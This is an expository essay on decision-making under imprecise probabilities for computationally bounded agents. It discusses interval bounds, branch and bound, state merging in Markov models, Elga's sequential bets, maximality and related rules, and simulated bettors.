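Suppose an agent has one precise probability distribution and three options, with payoffs between 0 and 10. There are too many states to go through quickly, so the agent pauses partway through adding up each option's expected utility. For option A, it has covered states with a total probability of 0.8, which contribute 6. The remaining states have a total probability of 0.2, so they can add between 0 and 2.

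| Option | Probability covered | Contribution so far | Most the rest can add | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 6–8 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 2–5 |
| C | 0.95 | 7 | 0.5 | 7–7.5 |

The agent can drop B at once, because B is worth at most 5 and A is worth at least 6. This is the interval dominance test applied to unfinished sums.

The ranges for A and C overlap, but they still limit what the agent can lose. If it takes C, the worst case is that C is worth 7 and A is worth 8, a loss of 1. If it takes A, the worst case is that A is worth 6 and C is worth 7.5, a loss of 1.5. So an agent that is ready to take C can gain at most 1 by thinking further. If the effort of finishing the sums would outweigh a gain of 1, the agent should take C now, wherever the true values lie within the ranges.

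If thinking takes little effort, the agent can work on A, which has the wider range. Suppose the agent evaluates states with another 0.15 of probability, and they contribute 0.3 to A's sum. A is now worth between 6.3 and 6.8, so the agent knows that C is better without having finished any of the sums. If the same states had contributed 0.9, A's range would be 6.9–7.4, and further thought would be worth at most 0.4.

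An agent that relies only on these limits may think for too long. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two values are independent, finishing the sums for A and C at the start is worth only about 0.15 on average. An agent that would lose 0.5 by finishing them should stop, but it cannot tell this from the ranges alone, because calculating the 0.15 requires probabilities for where the values lie within them.

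An agent that computes a separate range for each option also ignores anything the options have in common. Suppose two jobs offer the same bonus, which is hard to estimate but worth between 0 and 5, and are otherwise worth 2 and 1. Their ranges, 2 to 7 and 1 to 6, overlap, but an agent that compares the jobs directly can see that the first is better without estimating the bonus.

### Discarding many options at once

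Bounds save more computation when one bound covers many options. Branch and bound, a search method, divides the options into groups and discards any group whose upper bound is below the value of an option the agent has already found.

For example, suppose a bag holds 10 kg and there are four items to choose from: a lamp (5 kg, worth 50), a radio (4 kg, worth 36), a book (3 kg, worth 18) and a coat (2 kg, worth 10). There are 16 possible collections.

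1. The agent tries the lamp and the radio, which weigh 9 kg and are worth 86.
2. Without the lamp, the other three items are worth 64 at most, so the agent discards all eight collections that leave it out.
3. With the lamp but not the radio, the most it can get is 78, so it discards another four.
4. With both the lamp and the radio, neither of the other items fits, so 86 is the best total.

With 50 items, one bound that rules out every collection without the first item would remove half of the 1.1 quadrillion possible collections. But knapsack is NP-hard, so the bounds aren't guaranteed to be this useful on every problem. In bad cases, few groups of collections have an upper bound low enough for the search to discard them.

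The agent also has a usable answer if it stops early. After step 2, it has a collection worth 86 and knows that every remaining collection includes the lamp. If it could fill the last kilogram with part of the book, it would reach 92. No real collection can be worth more than that, so the agent loses at most 6 by stopping. Computer scientists use the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that gives a usable answer whenever it is interrupted and a better one if it runs longer.

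Branch and bound can also reduce the computation needed to handle several distributions. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, considers an agent that needs one policy to do well across several candidate models, either on average or in the worst case. Earlier methods used integer programming and could handle only small problems. A customised branch-and-bound method did much better in numerical experiments. One way to get an upper bound is to let the policy differ from model to model. The agent can then solve each model separately, and no single policy can do better than the result.

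### Merging states

Sometimes a model has too many states for the agent to calculate with. Twenty machines, each either working or broken, have 1,048,576 possible states. If the owner cares only about how many are broken, 21 states are enough. But if some machines break more often than others, the chance of another breakdown depends on which machines are still working, and the number broken doesn't show that.

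In the simplest case, an agent merges two states with daily failure chances of 0.2 and 0.3. The merged state's failure chance depends on how likely the system is to be in each original state, which the agent may be able to find out only by running the full model. But the chance is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.3, so it must lie in [0.2, 0.3]. If the system stays in the merged state until it fails, its chance of lasting three days is between 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.8³ = 0.512, however it moves between the two original states.

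Givan, Leach and Dean's *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (1997) introduced decision processes in which each transition probability and reward has an upper and a lower bound, and suggested using the bounds to represent differences among merged states. Their journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), describes these processes as an efficiently solvable special case of decision processes with imprecise parameters.

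A companion paper, Dean, Givan and Leach's *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (1997), explains how to decide which states to merge.

1. The agent chooses a tolerance ε between 0 and 1.
2. It groups states whose rewards differ by at most ε.
3. If two states in a group differ by more than ε in their chance of moving to some group under some action, it splits their group.
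4. It repeats step 3 until no group needs splitting.

The agent then solves the smaller model twice, once with pessimistic assumptions and once with optimistic ones. The pessimistic solution gives a policy and a lower bound on that policy's value in the original model. The optimistic solution gives an upper bound on the value of any policy. If the bounds are too far apart, the agent can choose a smaller ε and split the groups further. It can therefore start with a crude model and add detail only when needed.

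When a few variables describe a huge number of states, splitting a group involves logical operations that are NP-hard in general, although Dean and colleagues expect the worst case to be rare. The method also makes some arbitrary choices, so it may not find the smallest possible model. For example, if three states have failure chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and ε is 0.1, the middle one could join either of the others.

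A small ε does not guarantee a good answer either. A machine with a daily failure chance between 0.2 and 0.21 lasts between 4.8 and 5 days on average. An equally narrow interval, from 0.001 to 0.011, gives an average anywhere from 91 to 1,000 days. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) points out that the 1997 paper gave no explicit bound on the loss from merging, and derives one that depends on the quality of the grouping.

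The two solutions come from value iteration, which starts with rough values for the states and repeatedly recalculates each one from the values of the states that may follow. Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the pessimistic and optimistic versions are contracting for models with a continuous range of actions, which means that every round shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed proportion. An agent that stops early can therefore tell how far it may still be from the solution. If the proportion is 10%, for example, the error falls below a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds.

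### How much merging saves

*Computing Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains by Combining Lumping with Imprecision* (Erreygers and De Bock, 2018) applies the idea to systems that change over time without an agent's choices. Erreygers and De Bock start from a precise model, merge its states, and take the lowest and highest rate of change within each merged state. They tested the method on a network in which jobs pass through one server and then through several parallel ones, and compared their bounds with those of a merging method from 1994.

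| | Throughput | Average length of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| New bounds | 0.9826–0.9831 | 1.2664–1.2802 |
| Older bounds | 0.9676–0.9835 | 1.2507–1.3859 |
| Exact value | 0.9828 | 1.2734 |

The new range for queue length is about a tenth as wide as the old one. The bounds are valid after every round of the calculation and never get looser, so the agent can stop at any time. But the lower and upper bounds may settle at different numbers, because more rounds cannot restore the detail that merging removed.

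Erreygers and De Bock warn against merging every state that looks the same for the question at hand. Suppose an agent wants to know how often a queue is empty and uses only two states, "empty" and "not empty". The second state includes both a queue with one job, which may soon be empty, and a queue with 50 jobs, which will not be. The bounds on how quickly the queue empties would then be too wide to be of much use.

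In *Imprecise Markov Models for Scalable and Robust Performance Evaluation*, Erreygers, Rottondi and colleagues (2018) measured running times for models of an optical-fibre link. The link receives requests for narrow and wide channels, and its operator wants to know how often there is no room for a request. They compared the full model with two kinds of merged model, one using a single estimate for each unknown rate and the other using bounds. The table gives average times in seconds, with the same basic method used throughout.

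| Narrow channels | States, full model | States, merged model | Exact answer | Single estimates | Bounds for one policy | Bounds for all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,003 | 726 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 53,130 | 4,851 | 5.12 | 0.40 | 3.91 | 4.68 |
| 120 | 324,632 | 15,376 | 50.93 | 1.92 | 32.21 | 27.74 |
| 160 | 1,221,759 | 35,301 | over 120 | 6.20 | over 120 | 84.07 |

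On the smallest link, calculating bounds takes more than four times as long as finding the exact answer. Bounds save time on the larger links, but the time falls much less than the number of states. With 120 channels, the merged model has about a twentieth as many states, but calculating the bounds still takes more than half as long as finding the exact answer. On the largest link, calculating the bounds for one policy took longer than the two-minute limit, and one set took about 18 minutes.

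Single estimates are at least roughly ten times faster to compute than bounds, but they can mislead. They gave identical results for two ways of allocating channels that perform differently, and they were inaccurate for narrow requests at some levels of traffic. Bounds protect the operator from relying on such errors. They were very tight for wide requests but relatively loose for narrow requests at medium traffic, even for a policy where the single estimates were accurate. One set of bounds covers every policy that accepts requests whenever there is room, so the operator can use it before choosing a policy.

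Simulating the full model at high traffic took about 15 seconds whatever the size of the link, much less time than calculating bounds for the largest link. At low traffic, the simulation exceeded the time limit even on the smallest link, probably because blocked requests are then so rare that counting them accurately takes a long run. A simulation also produces an estimate with a margin of error, which doesn't guarantee where the true value lies.

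### Working backwards through a tree

Suppose an agent flips 20 coins in turn and stops if one lands tails. It knows only that each coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and it wants to find the lowest probability that all 20 land heads. It could calculate the result for every combination of 0.4s and 0.6s and take the smallest, but there are 1,048,576 combinations. Working backwards is much quicker. Before the last flip, the lowest probability of success is 0.4. One flip earlier it is 0.4 × 0.4, and so on, so the agent reaches the answer in 20 steps.

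De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, prove that an agent can work backwards through a tree whenever it has a separate set of distributions at each node for what happens next. At each node, it only needs the lower expectations of the nodes that follow. If a system moves among a fixed set of states, and the agent wants the lower expectation of something that depends only on the state after n steps, the computation time grows linearly with n. Checking every combination of extreme points from these sets, one for each node, takes exponential time.

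This is a large saving over listing extreme points, but not over using a single distribution. An agent with precise probabilities can also work backwards, a technique De Cooman and Hermans trace to Christiaan Huygens, who drew the first probability tree. For that agent, each step is a weighted sum instead of a search for a minimum. The result removes one objection to credal sets, but it isn't a reason for a bounded agent to adopt one.

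The method also lets the probability change from one step to the next. Suppose an agent flips one coin twice and wants bounds on the probability of exactly one head. If the coin's probability of heads is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the answer lies between 0.48 and 0.5. Working backwards gives 0.4 to 0.6, because the calculation can use one probability for the first flip and another for the second, depending on how the first one landed. These bounds are correct, since they contain the true range, but they are ten times as wide.

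### When bounds are too wide to help

Bounds usually widen as an agent combines them. With the 20 coins, the highest probability that all land heads is more than 3,000 times the lowest. Bounds on sums widen more slowly. If a plan has 100 parts and the agent knows the value of each to within 1, it knows the total only to within 100. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value in its range, the total will usually be within about 12 of the estimate. The agent can use this narrower margin only if it is willing to assign probabilities to its errors.

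Troffaes shows how errors add up when an agent approximates both its payoffs and its credal set. Suppose each option's payoffs are off by up to 5% of their range, and the probabilities in each distribution are off by up to 0.05 in total. To be sure of keeping every E-admissible option, the agent has to keep any option whose expected payoff, under some distribution in the approximate credal set, is within about 21% of the payoff range from the best option's expected payoff. This test may exclude very few options unless they differ a lot in value.

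The method of unfinished sums works well only if a few states carry most of the probability. If an agent has Schwarz's 50 propositions and every combination is equally likely, a billion combinations cover less than a millionth of the total probability, so after summing over them, each option's range is almost as wide as at the start. A cleverer method may exploit the structure of the problem, but no known method narrows the bounds quickly in every case, because approximating probabilities is NP-hard.

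### Unfinished calculations and imprecise beliefs

The agent choosing among A, B and C had a precise distribution. A's expected utility was a single number, which the agent had only bounded between 6 and 8 because it had not finished the sum. If that number is 6.5 and C's expected utility is 7.2, choosing A is a mistake according to the agent's own beliefs.

An agent with a credal set can finish its calculations and still have the same ranges. A's expected utility is then 6 under one distribution and 8 under another, and no single number between them is the correct one. If A is better than C under some distributions and worse under others, and they are the only serious candidates, maximality permits both, so choosing A is not a mistake.

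Both agents may be unable to rank A and C, even if C improves slightly. But more time to calculate could be worth up to 1 to the first agent and is worth nothing to the second.

Bounds from merging states are like bounds from an unfinished calculation, in that both enclose an exact value that has not been computed. The full model of the queue has an exact mean length of 1.2734, and finding bounds on it takes less computation. Erreygers and De Bock note that imprecise Markov chains were designed to represent uncertainty, but are also a "useful computational tool" for large precise models.

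Suppose an agent has a credal set under which A is worth between 6.8 and 7.4, but has calculated only that the range lies between 6 and 8. That is enough to reject B, whose upper expectation is at most 5, under interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility. An agent with imprecise beliefs can therefore use rough bounds to avoid much of the extra work that exact set-based rules require. But bounds that make a credal set easier to compute with do not explain why the agent should have one.

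The computational argument therefore supports intervals as intermediate results, which an agent can use whether or not its beliefs are precise. This partly answers Kaarel's complaint about a naive implementation of maximality, because a better implementation can reject many options with little computation. But the remaining options aren't necessarily all acceptable. If unfinished sums put A at 6–8 and C at 7–7.5, we can't yet conclude that A is as good a choice as C.

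## Choosing among the options a rule leaves open

When a rule permits several options, the agent still has to take one. If it faces only one decision, it can take any permitted option. Over several decisions, though, a series of permitted choices can leave the agent worse off, whatever happens, than another series it could have chosen.

### Two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, offers the two bets in Lingamneni's example one after the other. Suppose they are bets on whether it will rain tomorrow.

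- The dry bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The agent has to answer the first offer before it gets the second. It cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and doesn't change its opinion about rain between them.

If p is the probability of rain, the dry bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and the rain bet 25p − 10 dollars. An agent with a precise probability accepts the dry bet if p is below 0.6 and the rain bet if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Elga then considers an agent whose probability for rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. For this agent, the dry bet is worth between −$5 and $12.50 and the rain bet between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality permits it to refuse each bet when it is offered. If it refuses both, it gets nothing, although accepting both would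 have guaranteed it $5.

Elga rejects imprecise probabilities for perfectly rational agents because he finds no acceptable way to connect them to choices. Stricter rules avoid the double refusal but have a different problem. An agent that always acts on the midpoint of its range, 0.45, accepts both bets, but it must also put a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Someone who thinks the evidence is too thin for an exact probability should doubt an exact price just as much.

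Elga's argument is about perfect rationality, and he says the view he opposes has nothing to do with limits on computation. In a footnote, he grants that two theories based on maximin might be read as advice for non-ideal agents, and that his argument doesn't count against them if they are read that way. So a bounded agent could accept his conclusion about ideal agents and still use a credal set, though it would miss out on the same $5 if it refused both bets.

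### Whether refusing both is a mistake

Elga says he has no further argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and asks readers to imagine an agent doing it. Isaac Levi, a leading defender of credal sets, had already accepted that an agent may refuse both. In his view, the agent need not use the same distribution for both decisions. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also reject Elga's argument, because they think it assumes too much about what rational sequences of choices require.

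Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that refusing both bets doesn't break the principle that an agent should never choose an option if another is better in every state. Chandler's reason is that the agent never gets to choose between taking both and taking neither. At the first offer, it can't fix its answer to the second. By the second offer, its first answer has already ruled out either taking both or taking neither.

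Chandler also shows that some imprecise rules lead an agent that looks ahead to accept a bet. One example is maximin with a range of 0.1 to 0.8.

1. If I refuse the dry bet, I will also refuse the rain bet, because its lower expectation is −$7.50. I will end with nothing.
2. If I accept the dry bet, I will accept the rain bet too, because that guarantees $5, while the dry bet alone has a lower expectation of −$5.
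3. So I should accept the dry bet.

Chandler proves that an agent using maximin takes at least one bet whatever its range. The proof assumes that the agent is certain that it will choose rationally later, that its opinion about rain will stay the same, and that it will remember its first answer.

The same foresight doesn't help under maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance. These rules can permit either answer to the second offer whatever the agent did first, so the agent can't predict its own choice. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse the rain bet. Refusing the dry bet is still better whenever p is above 0.6, so maximality permits it to refuse the dry bet and then the rain bet. Chandler doesn't try to prove that an agent with this much foresight must take a bet. If it must, that is an objection to the permissive rules but not to maximin.

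Looking ahead also takes computation, because each further offer doubles the number of possible sequences of acceptances and rejections. If all the bets are on rain, the agent only needs to track how much it would win or lose if it rains and if it doesn't, but there may be no such simple summary for bets on many different events.

### Remembering earlier choices

Another reply keeps maximality but has the agent remember which options it has turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it disprefers to one it has turned down, and Sami Petersen has developed a formal policy of this kind. By refusing the dry bet, the agent turns down a sure $5. If it then refused the rain bet too, it would get nothing, which it disprefers to $5, so it has to accept the rain bet.

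Elga objects to several versions of this idea. In one, the agent's choices change its beliefs, so that refusing the dry bet narrows its range to 0.6–0.8. An agent that could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would then have to become confident of rain if it put on the poncho, even though its choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

In another version, the agent keeps its beliefs but plans to make its later choices fit its earlier ones. Elga imagines two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, is offered the rain bet. In the first, she has already refused the dry bet, and in the second, the rain bet is the only offer. Her beliefs and the stakes are the same in both, yet the plan requires her to accept in the first situation but not in the second. He sees nothing Sally cares about that could justify the difference. He makes the same objection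 to a rule that permits refusing either bet but forbids refusing both.

Elga stipulates that Sally can reconsider her plans without effort. A bounded agent thinks slowly and saves effort by keeping to its plans, so it has a reply that Sally lacks. As with habits, though, an agent with a precise probability can save the same effort.

How much the agent has to remember depends on what the bets are about. If they all concern rain, it needs to remember only two numbers, the ends of the range of probabilities that would justify everything it has done so far. It records this range separately from its beliefs, which stay at 0.1–0.8. After it refuses the dry bet, the recorded range is 0.6–0.8, and each later answer must be the best one under some probability in that range.

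With many events, each choice adds at least one constraint on the distributions that would justify the agent's past behaviour. Before choosing again, the agent has to check that some member of its credal set satisfies all the old constraints and any the new choice would add. After 1,000 choices, this check means solving a linear program with at least 1,000 constraints, even if the agent can list all the states. If the agent forgets a constraint, it may again end up with less than it could have had for certain.

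The agent can avoid all this by always acting on the same member of its set, but it then behaves exactly like an agent with a precise probability. Kaarel made a similar complaint about Thornley and Petersen's policy, which Kaarel read as permitting anything as long as the agent ends up looking like an expected utility maximiser. Kaarel said the remaining difference is purely psychological. Such a difference can matter a great deal for a bounded agent, because the amount of computation it needs depends on how it reaches its choices. But here, using a single distribution takes less computation than keeping a set and always acting on the same member.

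### Ways of picking

The table compares several ways of answering the two offers when p lies between 0.1 and 0.8 and maximality permits either answer to each.

| Way of picking | Result | Expected gain in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each bet | Refuses both one time in four | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin, but never refuse both | Always takes at least one | 6.25p (from 0.625 to 5) |
| Keep the status quo | Refuses both | 0 |
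| Maximin, one bet at a time | Refuses both | 0 |
| Maximin, looking ahead | Takes both | 5 |
| Minimax regret, one bet at a time | Takes both | 5 |

Tossing a coin for each bet is worth

½ × (15 − 25p) + ½ × (25p − 10) = 2.5

whatever p is. Taking both bets is worth twice as much under every distribution, so maximality itself would reject the coin-tossing policy if the agent compared policies before the offers came. Adding a memory ensures that the agent never refuses both, but the coin-tossing version is still worth less than taking both bets whenever p is below 0.8.

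The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should leave its present position only for an option that is better under every distribution. With 100 options, the agent then makes 99 comparisons with the status quo instead of the 9,900 that a full test of maximality requires. If several options beat the status quo, it still has to choose among them. The result also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts with neither bet refuses both and gets nothing, while one with the same beliefs that starts with both, and can give either back, keeps them and gains $5.

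Minimax regret can serve as a second rule when the first leaves several options open. Refusing the dry bet could cost the agent as much as $12.50 in expected value, and accepting it could cost at most $5, so the agent accepts. For the rain bet, the figures are $10 and $7.50, so the agent accepts that too. When an agent has to accept or refuse a single bet on one event, minimax regret always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, because the largest possible regrets from accepting and refusing are equal exactly when the bet's expected value at the midpoint is zero. Elga's objection to exact prices therefore also applies to minimax regret here.

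DiGiovanni treats narrowing the list as a separate problem. He first applies maximality. If he has time, he then looks for further principles of rational choice that would rule out more options, and finally picks from whatever is left. He also allows reasons that don't depend on an act's total consequences. For example, a promise to a friend might be a reason to choose one of two acts whose effects on the world he can't compare. This procedure makes sense for someone with time to reflect, but an agent that adopted a loose rule to avoid thinking would then have to think about how to choose among the remaining options.

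### How much a wide set permits

Kaarel argued that maximality can't save an agent much work without permitting almost every option. If the agent is to get by with knowing much less about the probabilities, it needs a wide set of probability distributions, and then few options have an alternative that is better under every distribution in the set.

Suppose an agent has 100 options, with middle estimates of their values of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. Each option's expected utility can be up to w higher or lower than its estimate, independently of the others. Maximality then permits every option whose estimate is within 2w of the highest, so the number of permitted options grows with w.

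| w | Options permitted | Average loss from picking at random, by the middle estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 51 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.95 |

Kaarel is right about very wide ranges, but the agent loses guidance gradually as the range widens, and it loses less when the options share their uncertainty. In the earlier example with options A, B, C, D and F, maximality still rejects D and F even if the probability of H can be anything from 0 to 1.

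*A note against the maximality rule* adds to Kaarel's worry by objecting that only the extremes of the agent's set of probability distributions affect which options the rule permits. If the agent's probability for rain lies between 0.7 and 0.8, maximality forbids a bet on dry weather. Adding a single distribution that gives rain a probability of 0.5 makes that bet permissible, even if the agent finds that distribution much less plausible than the rest.

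DiGiovanni accepts that his view may permit nearly everything when combined with an ethical theory that judges acts by their effects on everyone, however far in the future. He calls the verdict strange and disturbing, but blames the ethical theory rather than the credal set. He argues that calling the result a disaster assumes that someone so uncertain about the future still has some idea which acts are better. He also thinks it is a mistake to choose beliefs for the guidance they give. Kaarel replied that anyone whose way of thinking led to disaster should care about that.

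Whether DiGiovanni's reply works depends on where the imprecision comes from. If the evidence doesn't support any middle estimate, the losses in the table's last column are irrelevant, because the agent has no reason to judge its choices by those estimates. But if the ranges come only from unfinished calculations, picking at random does lose value. Kaarel's objection therefore counts against the computational argument for maximality even if DiGiovanni is right about thin evidence.

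### Complete class theorems

Kaarel's main positive argument for a single distribution came from complete class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorems imply that under suitable conditions, such as finitely many states and the freedom to randomise, every admissible policy maximises expected utility under some probability distribution.

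The two bets provide a small example.

| Policy | Gain if it rains | Gain if it doesn't | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take neither bet | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Take only the dry bet | −10 | 15 | 0.4 or less |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Take only the rain bet | 15 | −10 | 0.6 or more |

Taking neither bet is inadmissible, and each of the other three policies is best for some value of p. Kaarel called the theorems a "giant red arrow" towards expected utility maximisation and knew of nothing comparable in favour of maximality. DiGiovanni replied that the theorems don't identify which distribution to use. An agent with imprecise beliefs can take any of the three admissible policies, and an observer could afterwards describe it as maximising expected utility.

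DiGiovanni also claimed that choices under maximin and minimax regret maximise expected utility under some distribution in the agent's set. After Kaarel objected, DiGiovanni added that this holds only if the set includes all mixtures of its members and the agent can randomise. Kaarel accepted the qualified claim for a single choice but not for an agent's preferences as a whole.

Options A and B from the earlier example show why. A is worth 10p and B is worth 10 − 10p, where p is now the probability of H and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A fair coin toss between them is worth 5 whatever p is. If A and B are each improved by 0.5 and the original toss is left unchanged, the lowest expected value of each improved option is 4.5, so an agent that uses maximin still prefers the toss to either. An expected utility maximiser would prefer the toss to the improved A only if p were below 0.45, and to the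 improved B only if p were above 0.55. No single value of p meets both conditions, so an agent that might face either pair would reveal by its preferences that it isn't maximising expected utility.

The theorems count against using maximality without memory or a plan, because that can lead the agent to take neither bet, but they don't show that the agent's beliefs should be precise. They compare complete policies, which specify what to do in every situation, and leave out the effort of finding or following one. Kaarel agreed that nobody can hold a distribution over all possible worlds in their head, but saw the theorems as a reason to move some way towards that ideal, for instance by doing a Bayesian calculation to diagnose an illness. However, the theorems don't rank the inadmissible policies that a bounded agent may have to choose from.

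### Simulated bettors

In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe a simulation from their article *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024). The simulation compares precise and imprecise agents on a simple task. In each game, a computer player sees four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and can bet on the fifth. A number δ between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each game, sets the stakes.

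- A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ.
- A bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ.
- A player that abstains gets 0.

Players remember every toss across 1,000 games with the same coin, whose probability of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The precise player, Stan, starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After k heads in T tosses, Stan's probability for heads is (k + 1)/(T + 2), and Stan bets on heads if this is higher than δ. The imprecise players update a set of distributions and use nine decision rules.

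Stan made significantly more profit on average than the imprecise players. Its advantage was clearest when the coin was strongly biased. With other coins, some imprecise players matched it, but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often defend imprecise rules as cautious.

In a follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 games for each coin. After k heads in T tosses, the imprecise players' range for the probability of heads runs from (k + 1)/(T + 100) to (k + 99)/(T + 100). After 24 heads in 25 tosses, Stan's probability for heads is about 0.93, while the imprecise players' range is still 0.2 to 0.984. The table shows what some of the players do at that point if δ is 0.55, and their average choices over 1,000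 games when the coin's probability of heads was 0.9.

| Player | Choice after 24 heads in 25 tosses | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | Heads | 899 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimist (gives the upper expectation three times the weight of the lower) | Heads | 869 | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Abstain | 856 | 119 | 25 | 0 |
| Maximin | Abstain | 830 | 93 | 77 | 0 |
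| Interval dominance | Random | 830 | 93 | 0 | 77 |
| MaxEnt (uses the probability in the range closest to 0.5) | Tails | 835 | 165 | 0 | 0 |

A player that knew the bias would bet on heads whenever δ was below 0.9, which happened in about 900 games. Among the imprecise players, Optimist made the most profit and maximin the least. Minimax regret avoided net losses almost as well as Stan.

Interval dominance made about as little profit as maximin and had by far the most net losses. It did poorly because of the 77 games in which δ lies inside its range. In those games the rule permits all three actions, as maximality would, and the player picks one at random. Bets on heads and tails have opposite expected payoffs, so a random pick averages 0, the same as abstaining, but abstaining carries no risk.

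Radzvilas and colleagues also tried choosing the permitted action with the highest upper expectation. They tested this on a player that used interval dominance but updated its beliefs by Dempster–Shafer theory, another method for handling ranges of belief. The player did much better this way than when it picked at random.

The researchers attribute the imprecise players' poor results to slow learning, which they trace to the spread of the set. They use the term "ambiguity dilemma" for the conflict between representing a lack of evidence and making profitable decisions. If δ is equally likely to take any value, the chance that it falls inside the range equals the range's width, 98/(T + 100). This chance is 94% in the first game, 49% in the twentieth and 2% in the last, so δ would be expected to fall inside the range in about 77 games overall.

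But a wide starting range doesn't have to narrow slowly. The players at the two ends of this range treat their initial opinions as worth 100 tosses, whereas Stan treats its own as worth only two. A set could start with the same range, 0.01 to 0.99, but with every initial opinion worth two tosses. Its width would be 1.96/(T + 2), and δ would fall inside it in only about three games out of 1,000. The distributions at its ends would initially put nearly all their probability on the coin almost always landing the same way, which some defenders of credal sets may find hard to accept. Still, much of the gap between Stan and the imprecise players may come from how slowly their starting distributions change with new evidence.

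Stan's starting point also suits the task. Radzvilas and colleagues note that precise players with biased starting beliefs can do badly, and that their own results cover only repeated events with a fixed probability. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stan has done at least as well on this task as every other player examined so far. Stan also has less to calculate. It works out one fraction and compares it with δ, while an imprecise player works out two, applies a further rule and may then have to choose among several permitted actions.

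## How the verdict depends on which uncertainty goes into the set

The simulated bettors had to represent only one unknown quantity, the coin's bias, but most decisions involve several. An agent with a credal set can average over some unknowns and put others into the set, a division Kaarel objected to.

### Two unknowns and three options

Let M be the event that a merger goes through and E the event that a certain party wins an election. The two are independent, and an agent that averages over either event gives that event even odds. The agent has three options.

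- A pays 10 if M happens and nothing otherwise.
- B pays 9 if E happens and nothing otherwise.
- C pays 4.7 for sure.

If the agent averages over both unknowns, it has a single distribution and ranks A first. The table shows what happens when it puts M, E or both into the set, with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1.

| In the set | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Maximality permits | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
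|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | A | A | A |
| M | 0–10 | 4.5 | 4.7 | A, C | C | A |
| E | 5 | 0–9 | 4.7 | A, B | A | A |
| Both | 0–10 | 0–9 | 4.7 | A, B, C | C | C |

With only M in the set, C is worth 0.2 more than B under every distribution, so maximality rejects B. It permits C because A is worth less than C whenever the probability of M is below 0.47. With only E in the set, A is worth 0.3 more than C under every distribution, so maximality rejects C. It permits B, which is worth more than A whenever the probability of E is above 5/9. So maximin picks C under the first division and maximality rejects it under the second, although the payoffs and the agent's evidence are the same in both.

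Using a different rule for credal sets doesn't remove the problem. E-admissibility and interval dominance permit the same options as maximality in every row. The choice under minimax regret changes less, but it switches from A to C when both unknowns go into the set, because the maximum regret is then 9 for A and 5.3 for C.

Maximality permits A in every row because each set contains the distribution with even odds on both events, and A is best under that distribution. The division therefore affects only which other options, if any, maximality also permits.

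### What the objection claims

An agent can average over an unknown, which gives it the same probability in every distribution in the agent's credal set K, or put it into the set, which lets its probability vary across K. The objection is that this choice can change which options are permissible, even if the payoffs, the evidence and the weights used for averaging stay the same, and that the theory does not constrain the choice. The verdict then depends partly on a modelling decision. Kaarel called maximality unprincipled partly because "the split of uncertainties is unsatisfying".

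An agent with a single distribution doesn't have this problem. It can calculate A's value for each possible probability of M and then average the results, or it can do the whole sum at once. Both methods give 5 because each stage has weights. When an agent puts an unknown into the set, it drops the weights for that stage.

The earlier complaint that a range's exact endpoints are arbitrary is a separate issue. The example gives the same verdicts with a range of 0.44 to 0.56 as with a range of 0 to 1. With the narrower range and M in the set, A is worth between 4.4 and 5.6, maximality permits A and C, and maximin picks C. With E in the set instead, B is worth between 3.96 and 5.04, maximality permits A and B, and maximin picks A. An agent with a perfect method for finding a range's endpoints would still have to decide which unknowns should have a range.

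Formally, an averaged unknown has a range of zero width, from 0.5 to 0.5, so the division between averaged unknowns and those in the set can be treated as a question about endpoints. But shrinking a range of 0.44–0.56 to a point is more than a small adjustment to a vague boundary, because it means treating the evidence as supporting exactly even odds. Defenders of credal sets deny that it does when evidence is thin.

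The division also depends on how the agent describes its unknowns. Suppose M happens if two switches, set independently, are in the same position. The agent gives the first switch even odds of being up and puts the second into the set, with any probability q of being up. The probability of M is then

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

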